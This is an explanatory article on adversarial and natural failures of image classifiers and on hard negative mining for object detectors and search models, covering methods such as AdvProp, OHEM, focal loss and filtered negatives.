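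Xing and colleagues provide a more recent example with ℓ∞ attacks. Fine-tuning CLIP on perturbed ImageNet pictures with an existing method, PMG-AFT, raised its accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 1.14% to 39.42% and its accuracy on the unperturbed pictures by two points. But on ImageNet-A, accuracy without any attack fell from 29.71% to 12.32%. It fell to 13.32% with the researchers' own method, which fine-tunes on a million perturbed pictures from the web with their captions. Some of this loss may come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the perturbations, since further training of any kind can damage what CLIP learned from its original 400 million pictures. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a model fine-tuned in the same way on unperturbed pictures.

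### An exception: perturbed pictures as extra data

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) presents AdvProp, a training method that uses engineered perturbations and does well on ImageNet-A. The network trains on original pictures and perturbed copies, and its loss is the sum of the losses on each. Earlier attempts to train on both with ImageNet had lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. Xie and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network using the average and spread of the current batch. These differ between original and perturbed pictures, so a shared calculation suits neither. AdvProp keeps separate statistics for each kind, shares nearly all the other weights, and discards the statistics for perturbed pictures after training.

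AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A and by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet. The benefit depends heavily on network size. On ImageNet-A, the much smaller B0 gained 0.4 points, B3 0.1 and B5 5.0. Xie and colleagues regard the method as a way to prevent overfitting, which is more of a danger for large networks.

The apparent contradiction arises partly because standard adversarial training and AdvProp have different goals. Standard adversarial training is meant to produce a network that withstands attacks, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. EfficientNet-B3 scored 78.2% on them when trained only on perturbed pictures, against 81.7% with normal training. AdvProp is meant to improve accuracy on unperturbed pictures, and it uses perturbations as data augmentation, much as other methods use crops and colour changes. It also uses weak ℓ∞ perturbations,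 of at most four steps on the 256-step colour scale, and the evidence that adversarial training encourages shortcuts is weakest for that norm. Perturbations can therefore be useful for training against natural failures, but a network that withstands perturbations may still fail on natural examples.

### The case for a common root

Ford and colleagues argue that small adversarial perturbations exist because classifiers make ordinary mistakes on noisy pictures. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s independently to each colour value, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

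Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall, and that the clean picture is a distance d from it. Noise moves the picture in all directions at once, but only the movement straight towards the wall matters. That component follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, however many pixels the picture has. The error rate p is the chance that this component exceeds d, which gives:

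d = −s Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With s = 0.1, the nearest error is then only 0.23 away.

The noise is far longer than that, typically s√n, where n is the number of colour values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the noise has a length of about 5.5. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the length is about 39, nearly 170 times the distance to the nearest error. A classifier that survives 99% of very visible random disturbances can therefore still have an error at a distance no one would notice. Nobody meets such errors by accident, because nearly all of a random change goes in other directions. In the larger picture, a random change of length 0.23 typically moves the picture only about 0.0006 towards the nearest error.

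Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured, for each test picture, the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. For most pictures in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two were related almost as they would be for a flat boundary. One exception was a picture of a panda. The flat model predicted an error ("miniature poodle") at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack free to pick any wrong label found "indri" at 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the network would label about 38% of the noisy copies "indri".

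The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality bounds the distance to errors without assuming a flat boundary. If a classifier errs on a share p of the noisy copies of a picture, with p below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −s Φ⁻¹(p) of an error, where s is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A flat boundary puts errors as far away as this bound allows. However, the bound applies to distances from the noisy copies, not from the clean picture that an attacker usually starts with.

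Ford and colleagues make a good case that errors on noisy images and small adversarial perturbations have a common cause, a nearby decision boundary, but this doesn't explain all natural failures. If the account is right, a method that moves the boundary farther away should help against both noise and attacks, and on CIFAR-10 adversarial training did. It also helped with blur, but it hurt on fog and low contrast. With the most severe contrast change, the adversarially trained network scored 55.3% and the ordinary one 85.7%. The theory applies even less to a photograph of a fox on a beach, because it isn't a noisy version of any picture that the classifier gets right.

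### Non-robust features and oversized categories

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the images that predict the label well but make no sense to people and can be reversed by a tiny change. They call these patterns non-robust features. Training only for accuracy doesn't discourage a network from using them, so an attacker can change its prediction by erasing the patterns that belong to the right label and adding those of another.

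Their best-known evidence comes from deliberately mislabelled pictures. They perturbed a picture of a dog until a network classified it as a cat, labelled it "cat", and did the same throughout the training set. Nearly all the labels look wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on these pictures does well on ordinary, unaltered test pictures, so the perturbations must contain patterns that really are associated with cats. This could also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar pictures will tend to learn similar patterns.

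On this account, engineered perturbations and natural failures are related because both exploit shortcut features. In a natural failure, the feature is already in the scene, such as sand under a cow, and anyone can see it. But Moayeri and colleagues found, in a contrived experiment, that a shortcut can also make a network harder to attack. They gave CIFAR-10 pictures a slight red or green tint that predicted the category, and networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate under attack, as long as the tint stayed reliable in the test pictures.

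Non-robust features may not explain every perturbation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful.

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They consider all the images, including meaningless ones, that a network assigns to a category with more than 90% confidence, and estimate in how many independent directions these images vary. Photographs of a CIFAR-10 category vary in about 10 or 20 directions, depending on the method, while the images that an ordinary network assigns to the category vary in about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Because volume grows exponentially with dimension, the network classifies vastly more images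 as cats than people do, which they call "exponential misalignment". If the region of images classified as cats extends in almost every direction, every dog picture is close to it.

The same holds for CLIP. Images that match "a photo of a bedroom" vary in over 135,000 of 150,528 directions, and so do images that match a string of random letters. Across 18 networks with different degrees of robustness, those with lower-dimensional categories withstood attacks better, as the theory predicts. Even in the most robust networks, the dimension of the categories was far from that of real photographs.

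Two things weaken the argument as an explanation. First, the researchers found each sample by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident, so a high dimension partly restates the fact to be explained, that one can push a network to "cat" from almost any starting point. Second, their simplified mathematical model correctly predicts that the distance from a random image to the category falls as the dimension rises, but the predicted fall is from about 22 to about 7, which is still much larger than an adversarial perturbation. A perturbation of 8/255 per colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of at most 1.7.

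Most of this enormous region is irrelevant to natural failures, because a camera produces only photographs, while an attacker can choose any input in the region. A network could stop classifying noise as cats and still mistake a real fox for a flamingo.

### Cases in between

Some failures have features of both kinds. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017), Zhao and colleagues look for realistic inputs near a given one. They first train a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers (a code) into a picture, and an inverter that turns a picture back into a code. Then they search outwards from the code of the original picture:

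1. Pick random codes at a small distance from the original code.
2. Generate a picture from each one and give it to the classifier.
3. If every label stays the same, move outwards and try again.
4. Otherwise, return the altered picture whose code is nearest to the original.

The search needs only the classifier's answers, not its weights. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that on handwritten digits, the search changes pixels around the strokes, whereas ordinary attacks scatter noise. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, notes that Zhao and colleagues also used the method on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The title of Zhao and colleagues' paper calls these examples natural because of how they look, but they are not natural adversarial examples in the sense used here, because a program made them to cause an error.

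In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) search over descriptions instead of codes. A language model that can also read images proposes changes to a photograph's background, weather, or materials and colours, and an image editor makes them. Each edit's score is the classifier's highest confidence in a wrong label minus its confidence in the right one, so a score above zero means the classifier got the image wrong. The program refines the best edit, combines it with others if that raises the score, and stops after at most 100 queries.

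On ResNet-50, this method fooled the classifier more often than the best earlier method in the comparison, which succeeded on 82.62% of pictures. Many of the edits also worked on other pictures of the same category, and some worked on other classifiers. If a certain kind of fog makes a classifier miss buses in general, that is closer to an ordinary distribution shift than to a perturbation that fits one picture. But the results depend on the edited pictures still showing the original object, and the language model that proposed the edits was also used to check whether they looked natural.

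Small changes can also cause errors without an attacker. Ford and colleagues tested a network that correctly classified 57% of very noisy ImageNet pictures, but only 10% when the same kind of pictures were saved as JPEG files. The label for one picture changed from "space shuttle" at 99% confidence to "submarine" at 52%, though people can hardly tell the two versions apart. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families on everyday edits such as compression, brightness changes and blur. The edits shifted every model's internal descriptions of the pictures, and blur like that of frosted glass lowered one classifier's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%. The size of a change therefore doesn't show whether someone computed it to cause an error.

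### Exposure and attack

The two kinds of failure call for different estimates of risk. Natural failures add up with use. A system that errs on one input in a million will make about 1,000 errors in a billion decisions, and a fleet of 10,000 cars that each make ten decisions a second will reach a billion in under three hours. Halving the error rate halves the expected number of errors. The errors may also cluster, since a system that fails in a certain kind of fog may make all of them on one morning.

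The transfer of natural failures between models matters in practice because a second model is useful as a check only to the extent that its errors differ from the first's. If two models each err on one input in a million, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same input about 0.001 times in a billion decisions. If they err on the same inputs, both will be wrong 1,000 times.

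Error rates this low are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a system errs less than once in a million inputs, a developer needs about three million random test inputs without a single error. A filtered test set such as ImageNet-A can't replace them, because its scores don't estimate how often a system errs on random inputs.

An attacker needs only one error and may be able to reuse it. Halving the set of errors may therefore give no protection if the attacker can still reach any that remain. An attacker who can choose any input can also submit a natural failure.

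Uber's self-driving system failed without an attacker on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car using it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

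According to the investigators, the probable cause was that the human operator was looking at her phone instead of watching the road. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. A person could therefore have made sense of the scene that the system kept mislabelling. The wrong labels were harmful because the system was designed to stop using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path each time the label changed. If it had kept using them, it could have worked out that something was moving into its lane, even without labelling her correctly.

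## Hard negative mining in object detectors

A detector that examines 100,000 windows in each photograph will average one false alarm per photograph if it wrongly accepts just one negative in 100,000. Training on randomly chosen negatives rarely produces a detector that selective, so developers use hard negative mining.

### Why random negatives fail

Suppose a developer has 120 photographs without the target, each with 100,000 windows, and the first version of the detector accepts 0.1% of the windows. That makes 12,000 false alarms among 12 million windows. A random sample of 10,000 windows would include about ten of them, and the rest would be windows the detector already rejects, mostly sky, wall and grass. Running the detector over all 120 photographs finds all 12,000.

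Rowley and colleagues trained their face detector with 120 pictures of scenery, which contain 146,212,178 windows at all positions and sizes. A typical training run used about 8,000 of these windows, or about one in 18,000.

The developer could draw a bigger random sample instead, but it would take a million windows to include 1,000 of the false alarms, and a large surplus of negatives can make a classifier miss positives. Sung and Poggio had this problem with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new window the label of the most similar training example. They had 43,166 non-faces and 4,150 faces. On good-quality portraits, it found 65.1% of the faces, while a small neural network using the same measurements found 96.3%. Their explanation is that non-faces probably outnumber faces by ten to one near the border between the two groups, so a real face there usually has a non-face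 as its closest neighbour.

### Mining in rounds

Sung and Poggio started with all their face examples and a small set of non-face examples, and after each round of training they added the detector's new false alarms to the non-faces. The trained network made no errors on its 47,316 examples, so the false alarms needed to improve it further had to come from other pictures.

Rowley and colleagues started with 1,000 negatives made of random pixels. They scanned one scenery picture at a time and added at most 250 of its false alarms, chosen at random, to the training set, so collecting 8,000 took at least 32 rounds. The limit probably kept a single cluttered picture from dominating the training set. They started each round from the previous round's weights instead of training a new network.

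Hard negative mining alone still left too many false alarms. Rowley and colleagues tested their networks on 130 pictures with 507 faces and about 83 million windows. The first network wrongly accepted only one window in 47,002, but that meant 1,768 false alarms, or nearly 14 per picture. They got better results by requiring two networks to agree. The percentages below are calculated from their counts, with each face counted once.

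| System | Faces found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 470 | 1,768 | 92.7% | 21.0% |
| Network 2 | 466 | 1,546 | 91.9% | 23.2% |
| Both networks accept the same window | 441 | 209 | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Both agree, after removing isolated and overlapping detections | 433 | 63 | 85.4% | 87.3% |

Agreement between networks helps because networks that start from different random weights mine different negatives and end up with different weaknesses. Some windows are still hard negatives for both networks, much as errors on ImageNet-A transfer between classifiers. If the two networks' errors were independent, both would wrongly accept the same window about 0.03 times in 83 million, but they did so 209 times.

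Mining in rounds is a heuristic. In *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) note that developers who apply it to neural networks or boosted decision trees usually run only one round, and that it has no proof of convergence.

### The cache algorithm

In 2005, Dalal and Triggs used hard negative mining to train a pedestrian detector built on a support vector machine (SVM), and their design won the PASCAL object detection challenge the following year. In 2010, Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues proved in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* that mining can give an SVM exactly the same result as training on every window.

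An SVM of this kind describes a window x by a list of numbers, Φ(x), and computes a score f(x) = β · Φ(x), where β is a list of weights. It accepts the window if the score is above zero. Let y be +1 for a positive and −1 for a negative. Training chooses the weights that minimise

L(β) = ½‖β‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x))

The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant C sets how much errors matter. A negative that scores −3 has zero loss. One that scores +0.5 is a false alarm and has a loss of 1.5. A negative that scores −0.4 has a loss of 0.6 even though the detector rejects it, because an SVM wants every negative to score −1 or lower. Felzenszwalb and colleagues therefore call an example hard if y f(x) is below 1 and easy if it is above 1. Their algorithm works with a cache, a small part of the full training set:

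1. Train the SVM on the cache until it reaches the minimum.
2. Check the full training set for hard examples, and stop if the cache already contains all of them.
3. Remove easy examples from the cache, as many as desired.
4. Add at least one of the missing hard examples and return to step 1.

A toy detector shows why the definition of a hard negative has to include negatives that the detector barely rejects. Suppose the detector uses a single measurement, x, and its SVM penalizes errors heavily enough to put the boundary halfway between the nearest positive and the nearest negative. Those two points then score +1 and −1. The data consist of one positive, at x = 10, and eight negatives, at the integers from 0 to 7.

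| Examples in the cache | Score | Boundary | Hard examples missing from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | (x − 5)/5 | 5 | 1 to 7 |
| 10, 0 and 6 | (x − 8)/2 | 8 | 7 |
| 10, 6 and 7 | (x − 8.5)/1.5 | 8.5 | None |

In the second row, the negative at 7 scores −0.5. The detector rejects it, so a search for only false alarms would find nothing and stop with the boundary at 8. The cache algorithm adds the negative at 7, drops the easy one at 0, and ends with the boundary at 8.5, the same as training on all nine examples would give.

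The general proof is short. Call the full training set D and the cache C. Each example adds a loss of zero or more, so for any weights, the objective on D is at least as large as on C. When the algorithm stops with weights β, every example outside the cache has zero loss, and the two objectives are equal. For any other weights β′, this gives

L_D(β′) ≥ L_C(β′) ≥ L_C(β) = L_D(β)

No other weights do better on the full set, and the objective has a single minimum, so β is the solution to the full problem.

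The algorithm must also stop. Removing easy examples doesn't change the minimum, because they have zero loss at β and at all nearby weights, and the objective is convex, so a local minimum is also global. Adding a missing hard example raises the value of the minimum. That value therefore rises in every round, so the algorithm never returns to an earlier cache, and there are only finitely many possible caches.

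In practice, Felzenszwalb and colleagues relaxed the procedure. They scanned the background pictures in order until the cache filled the available memory, and they ran a fixed number of rounds instead of continuing until the cache held every hard example. Their detector combines a coarse template for the whole object with finer templates for its parts, but the training pictures had no labels for the parts' positions. The objective is convex only while the part positions in the positive examples stay fixed, so the guarantee covers one step of training, and the complete procedure can still settle on a suboptimal solution.

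The resulting detector had the highest score in 9 of the 20 categories of the 2008 PASCAL challenge. Many of its remaining false alarms were near misses, such as horses reported as cows. The 20 most confident false alarms for "cat" were all on real cats. The detector had put its box around the face, but the challenge required the box to match one drawn around the whole visible animal.

### Online hard example mining

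In the early neural-network detectors R-CNN and SPPnet, a neural network described each region of a picture, but an SVM trained on mined negatives still classified it. Their successor, Fast R-CNN, used the network itself to classify regions and dropped hard negative mining.

Shrivastava and colleagues explain that hard negative mining would make training a neural network very slow. Mining alternates between searching with a frozen model and training on what the search found. A neural network learns through hundreds of thousands of small updates, and it would have to be frozen while it scanned tens or hundreds of pictures before each batch of updates. Fast R-CNN used rules of thumb to choose its training examples instead. A separate program proposed about 2,000 regions per picture that might contain an object, and each update used 128 regions from two pictures, a quarter of them objects. The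 background regions had to overlap slightly with a real object, because such regions were assumed to be the confusing ones. This rule misses difficult backgrounds that are far from any object.

Online hard example mining (OHEM) shrinks the search to fit inside a single update:

1. The main part of the network processes the whole picture once.
2. The smaller final part classifies all of the roughly 2,000 regions, and the program computes the loss for each.
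3. The program picks the region with the highest loss, discards other regions that overlap heavily with it, and continues down the list until it has 64 regions from each picture.
4. The network updates its weights using only these regions.

Step 3 discards overlapping regions so that a mistake isn't counted several times when several boxes surround the same confusing shape. The extra computation is moderate because all regions share the result of step 1. With the larger of the two networks tested, an update took 1.00 seconds instead of 0.57.

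Online hard example mining (OHEM) is named for "examples" because it selects hard positives as well as hard negatives. Ordinary Fast R-CNN loses about three points of accuracy without a fixed share of object regions in each training batch. OHEM doesn't need that fixed share, because the loss on a neglected category rises until its regions are selected.

The usual measure of accuracy for detectors is average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The table gives its mean over all categories, as a percentage, for two editions of the PASCAL test and for COCO, a larger and harder dataset.

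| Test | Fast R-CNN | Fast R-CNN with OHEM |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 67.2 | 69.9 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| COCO | 19.7 | 22.6 |

The COCO scores are low partly because COCO's metric also requires predicted boxes to fit objects more tightly. Under the looser PASCAL metric, OHEM raised the score on COCO from 35.9 to 42.5.

To check whether OHEM's improvement came from processing all the regions rather than choosing the hard ones, Shrivastava and colleagues trained on nearly all the regions at once, with a learning rate tuned for the bigger batch. This raised the VOC 2007 score to 68.7, about halfway from the baseline to OHEM's 69.9. Using more regions and choosing hard ones both seem to help, although the differences are small and come from few training runs.

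The gains also varied between categories. On VOC 2007, OHEM raised the detection score for bottles by 8.7 points but lowered the scores for aeroplanes by 3.4 points and sofas by 2.5. On VOC 2012, aeroplanes and sofas each improved by about a point, so the earlier losses may have been due to chance. Shrivastava and colleagues do not explain why bottles, chairs and television sets benefit most.

### Focal loss

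Fast R-CNN handles only about 70 background regions for every object, because its proposal step discards most of the picture. One-stage detectors skip that step and classify around 100,000 boxes per picture, nearly all of them background. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) train on all of these boxes and change how much each one counts.

If *p* is the probability that the detector gives to the correct answer for a box, focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy loss, −ln *p*, by a factor that shrinks as *p* rises:

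FL = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

With γ = 0, focal loss is the same as cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 works best. At that setting, a box with *p* = 0.9 has 1% of its cross-entropy loss, while a box with *p* = 0.1 has 81%.

Suppose a picture has 100,000 easy negatives with *p* = 0.99 and ten hard examples with *p* = 0.1. The table gives each group's total loss and total push. Push is the slope of the loss with respect to the detector's raw scores, and it measures how strongly the group acts on those scores during an update.

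| | 100,000 easy negatives | Ten hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, total loss | 1,005 | 23 |
| Focal loss with γ = 2, total loss | 0.10 | 18.7 |
| Cross-entropy, total push | 1,000 | 9.0 |
| Focal loss with γ = 2, total push | 0.30 | 11.0 |

The easy negatives account for 98% of the cross-entropy loss, although the detector already classifies all of them correctly. Focal loss reduces their share to about 0.5%.

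The example exaggerates how badly cross-entropy does, since it assumes that the easy negatives stay at 0.99. As training continues, the detector can become more confident about them. At 0.9999, their total loss would be only 10, less than that of the ten hard examples. Lin and colleagues' first attempt with cross-entropy gave every box an initial 50% chance of containing an object, and training broke down. In a picture with 100,000 negatives, the total push from the background would then be 50,000. When they started at 1%, which cuts the push to 1,000, cross-entropy reached an average precision of 30.2 on COCO.

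Giving objects a larger fixed weight than background raised average precision to 31.1, and focal loss raised it to 34.0. A fixed weight can make up for the number of negatives, but it counts a blank wall as much as a face-like patch of leaves. More focus is not always better, as γ = 5 gave 32.2. Lin and colleagues also combined focal loss with a fixed weight, and the best setting at γ = 2 weighted objects by 0.25 and background by 0.75. Objects can take the smaller weight despite being rarer because focal loss has already removed most of the background's influence.

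Lin and colleagues also compared focal loss with OHEM in the same one-stage detector, using a larger network. Focal loss scored 36.0, while the nine OHEM settings scored between 24.0 and 32.8. OHEM ignores the easy boxes, whereas focal loss gives each of them a small weight. The comparison is fair for one-stage detectors, but it doesn't show that OHEM is the weaker method in Fast R-CNN, for which Shrivastava and colleagues designed it. Lin and colleagues were also testing their own method against their own implementation of OHEM, though they report trying other settings without success.

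The exact formula for focal loss matters little. A different curve that also gives less weight to boxes the detector classifies well scored 33.8, compared with 34.0 for the original. Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite of robust loss functions, which reduce the influence of examples with very large errors in case they are outliers. A mislabelled negative also has a large error, so focal loss concentrates on it, as hard negative mining does.

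### Detectors without a separate search

RetinaNet, the one-stage detector that Lin and colleagues built around focal loss, does not mine hard negatives. It trains on every candidate box, and focal loss gives the easy ones less weight. It scored 39.1 AP on COCO, compared with 33.2 for the best earlier one-stage detector in their comparison and 36.8 for the best two-stage detector. Some of that lead comes from its network design and a longer training schedule.

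Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, a successor to Fast R-CNN, are often trained without hard negative mining because their first stage is itself a rough detector that cuts the candidates down to one or two thousand regions. These regions are likely to contain objects or resemble them, so even a random sample of the remaining background is fairly difficult. Training then typically uses three background regions for each object.

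An older alternative uses summary statistics of the negatives instead of individual examples. Girshick (2013) trained a part-based detector like that of Felzenszwalb and colleagues with linear discriminant analysis (LDA) in place of an SVM. LDA uses a formula to calculate the weights from the average of the negatives' features and how those features vary together. A single unusual window hardly changes the average, so there is no need to search for hard negatives. For the same reason, LDA can't adjust its boundary to a few particularly confusing windows the way an SVM can.

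Focal loss and OHEM became practical because a neural network can score every candidate in an image in one pass. Each update can therefore use the current model's mistakes without pausing training to search for them. A separate search is still useful when hard negatives lie outside the labelled training images or when there are too many candidates to score.

### Mining from video

A good detector makes few mistakes on the pictures it was trained on, so its developers need new pictures to find more mistakes. Checking its output by hand takes a lot of work because people have to look at many correct detections for each false alarm they find.

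Jin and co-authors (2018) used a detector's own output on unlabelled video to find its mistakes. A real face normally stays in view for many frames, so if the detector reports a face in one frame and nothing at that spot just before or after, the program treats the report as a false alarm and saves it as a hard negative. If the detector follows an object steadily but loses it for a single frame, the program saves that frame as a hard positive.

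Such flickers are rare, but an hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames. If one frame in a thousand contained an isolated false alarm, that hour would supply about 108 hard negatives with no human labelling. Jin reports significant improvements from retraining detectors on these examples, even though some are mislabelled. For example, a person who turns towards the camera for an instant could be labelled as a negative.

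The method is also least likely to find the most persistent errors. If a poster or a pattern in the brickwork fools the detector in every frame, the error looks like a steady, correct detection, so the program won't save it. Mining in rounds doesn't have this problem because it uses pictures known to contain no targets.

Rowley and colleagues had used a similar idea within single pictures. Their detector usually found a real face at several neighbouring positions and sizes, while false alarms tended to appear at only one. Keeping only detections in clusters of at least three, and removing overlaps, cut the false alarms on which two networks agreed from 209 to 8 but raised the number of missed faces from 66 to 107. They used the pattern to clean up the detector's output, whereas Jin uses isolation in time to collect training data.

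### Hard negative phrases

Some newer detectors have no fixed list of targets. The user types a phrase such as "striped umbrella", and the model has to find everything in the picture that matches. For these detectors, a negative is a picture paired with a phrase for something it does not contain. Almost any phrase is a negative for almost any picture, but most are too easy to teach the model much, such as "glacier" for a picture of a kitchen. The model may learn a lot from a harder negative, such as "teapot" for a kitchen with a kettle on the stove but no teapot.

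*From Coarse to Fine-grained Concept based Discrimination for Phrase Detection* (2021) finds such phrases with a table of confusions. For each phrase, the program records which wrong regions the model tends to select and looks up the correct phrases for those regions. If the model often selects trucks when given the phrase "car", then "truck" becomes a hard negative for "car". The program updates the table every three epochs (full passes through the training data) because the model's confusions change as it learns.

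Two different phrases can both be right for the same picture, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with windows. A car is also a vehicle, so "vehicle" would be a mislabelled negative for a picture of a car. The program uses WordNet, a database of word meanings, to remove pairs in which one term is a kind of the other.

*SAM 3* (2025) presents a much larger system of this type, built by Meta, that outlines every object matching a short noun phrase. Its hard negatives are phrases that match nothing in the picture but for which an earlier generation of the model outlined something anyway. This applies Sung and Poggio's procedure to phrases, using one generation's mistakes as negatives for the next.

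The researchers varied the number of hard negative phrases per picture and found that more of them improved every measure. The largest improvement was in a measure of whether the model correctly decides that the phrase applies to anything in the picture at all. This measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four possible outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

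TN is the number of negatives that the model correctly rejects. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

It makes sense that hard negatives affect this measure most. Suppose that 50 phrases match something in their pictures and 50 do not, and that the model accepts 48 of the matching phrases but also 20 of the others. Its coefficient is 0.60. If training on hard negatives cuts the 20 false alarms to 5 and changes nothing else, including the outlines around objects that are there, the coefficient rises to 0.86.

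SAM 3 is still weak at judging whether the phrase applies to a picture after this training. The researchers tried replacing its judgement with that of a separate AI verifier, a model trained to check the results. The coefficient rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on average over seven kinds of picture, and from 0.76 to 0.91 in one of them.

Developers can also write hard negatives instead of mining them. *Conversational Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a model that follows longer requests, about parts, surfaces and uses of objects as well as whole objects. An automatic data generator supplied its negative prompts, which sound plausible but match nothing in the picture. The researchers report that training on these prompts also made the model better at rejecting simple requests it had not been trained on, such as "Segment the tiger" for a picture without a tiger. A generator can produce as many negatives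 as developers want, but they don't know which ones the current model would get wrong unless they test it on them.

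## When hard negative mining goes wrong

Sung and Poggio mined their non-faces from pictures without any faces, so every hard negative they collected had the right label. Search engine developers can't be sure of this, because dozens of passages among millions may answer a question although annotators have marked only one as correct. A good search model ranks the unmarked answers near the top too, so developers who look for hard negatives there may label correct answers as wrong.

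### Mislabelled negatives

Many search engines compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. One network turns the question into an embedding, another does the same for every passage, and the engine returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. To train such networks, developers usually minimise a contrastive loss, which Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, define for one question as

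L = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the question's similarity to the labelled positive, sᵢ is its similarity to the i-th negative, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Each update raises s⁺ and lowers every sᵢ, pushing each negative away in proportion to exp(sᵢ/τ). At a temperature of 0.05, a negative with similarity 0.8 is pushed about 160,000 times as hard as one with similarity 0.2, because exp(0.6/0.05) is e¹². At a temperature of 0.2, the ratio is only about 20.

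Wrong labels make this otherwise useful weighting harmful. Suppose the labelled positive has a similarity of 0.75, an unlabelled passage that also answers the question has 0.8, and 1,000 irrelevant passages have 0.2. At a temperature of 0.05, the unlabelled answer receives over 99% of the total push, so nearly the whole update trains the network to reject a correct answer.

A random negative is rarely mislabelled. If 50 of 8.8 million passages answer a question, a random draw picks one of them about once in 176,000 tries. Mined negatives are far more likely to be mislabelled because, as *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) points out, they are the passages the search model scores as most relevant.

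In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) checked for unlabelled positives in MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with questions from Bing's search logs. Each question has only 1.1 labelled positives on average. For 100 questions, they read the top-ranked passages that had no positive label, and about 70% of these answered the question or were highly relevant to it. When a question asked for the name of the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon, the top-ranked unlabelled passage correctly named the Thompson test. Ordinary mining would have used that passage as a negative.

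The effect on training was severe. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage. A score of 100 means a relevant passage always ranks first. Passages ranked below tenth count as zero.

| Negatives used in training | MRR |
|---|---|
| Positives of other questions | 33.32 |
| The same, plus unfiltered hard negatives | 26.03 |
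| The same, plus filtered hard negatives | 36.38 |

Unfiltered mining isn't always harmful. Wischounig and colleagues report that ANCE, a method that repeatedly mines new negatives during training, scored 33.0, versus 26.1 for random negatives and 29.9 for negatives from a keyword search. But Qu and colleagues had already scored 33.32 without mining, partly by comparing each question with about 4,000 other questions' positives, so their model probably had less to gain from hard negatives.

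### Filtering and relabelling

Qu and colleagues filtered their negatives with a cross-encoder, a network that reads the question and the passage together. A cross-encoder judges relevance better than a comparison of two embeddings, but it is too slow to run on all 8.8 million passages for every question, so they ran it only on the passages that mining had already selected. They kept a passage as a negative if it scored below 0.1, and in a manual check, over 90% of the labels chosen this way were right. For the Achilles tendon question, the filter kept a passage about measuring children's tendons with ultrasound.

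The cross-encoder also learned from MS MARCO's incomplete labels. However, its training negatives were drawn at random from the top 1,000 passages for each question, and unlabelled answers are presumably much rarer across the top 1,000 than at the very top.

*NV-Retriever* (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024) uses the labelled positive's score to set a limit for the negatives. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which applies the method to search over images of document pages, keeps only negatives whose similarity to the question is below 95% of the positive's. If the positive scores 0.80, for example, the limit is 0.76. This relative limit adapts to each question, whereas a fixed one would be too strict for some questions and too lax for others. But because the rule uses only the score, it would discard a real hard negative at 0.78 and keep a page at 0.74 that answers the question but isn't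 labelled as a positive.

*Reason to Contrast* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar relative limit to the scores of a stronger model that compares the query and the candidate directly. It reports a gain of about 1% on a benchmark of text, image and video search.

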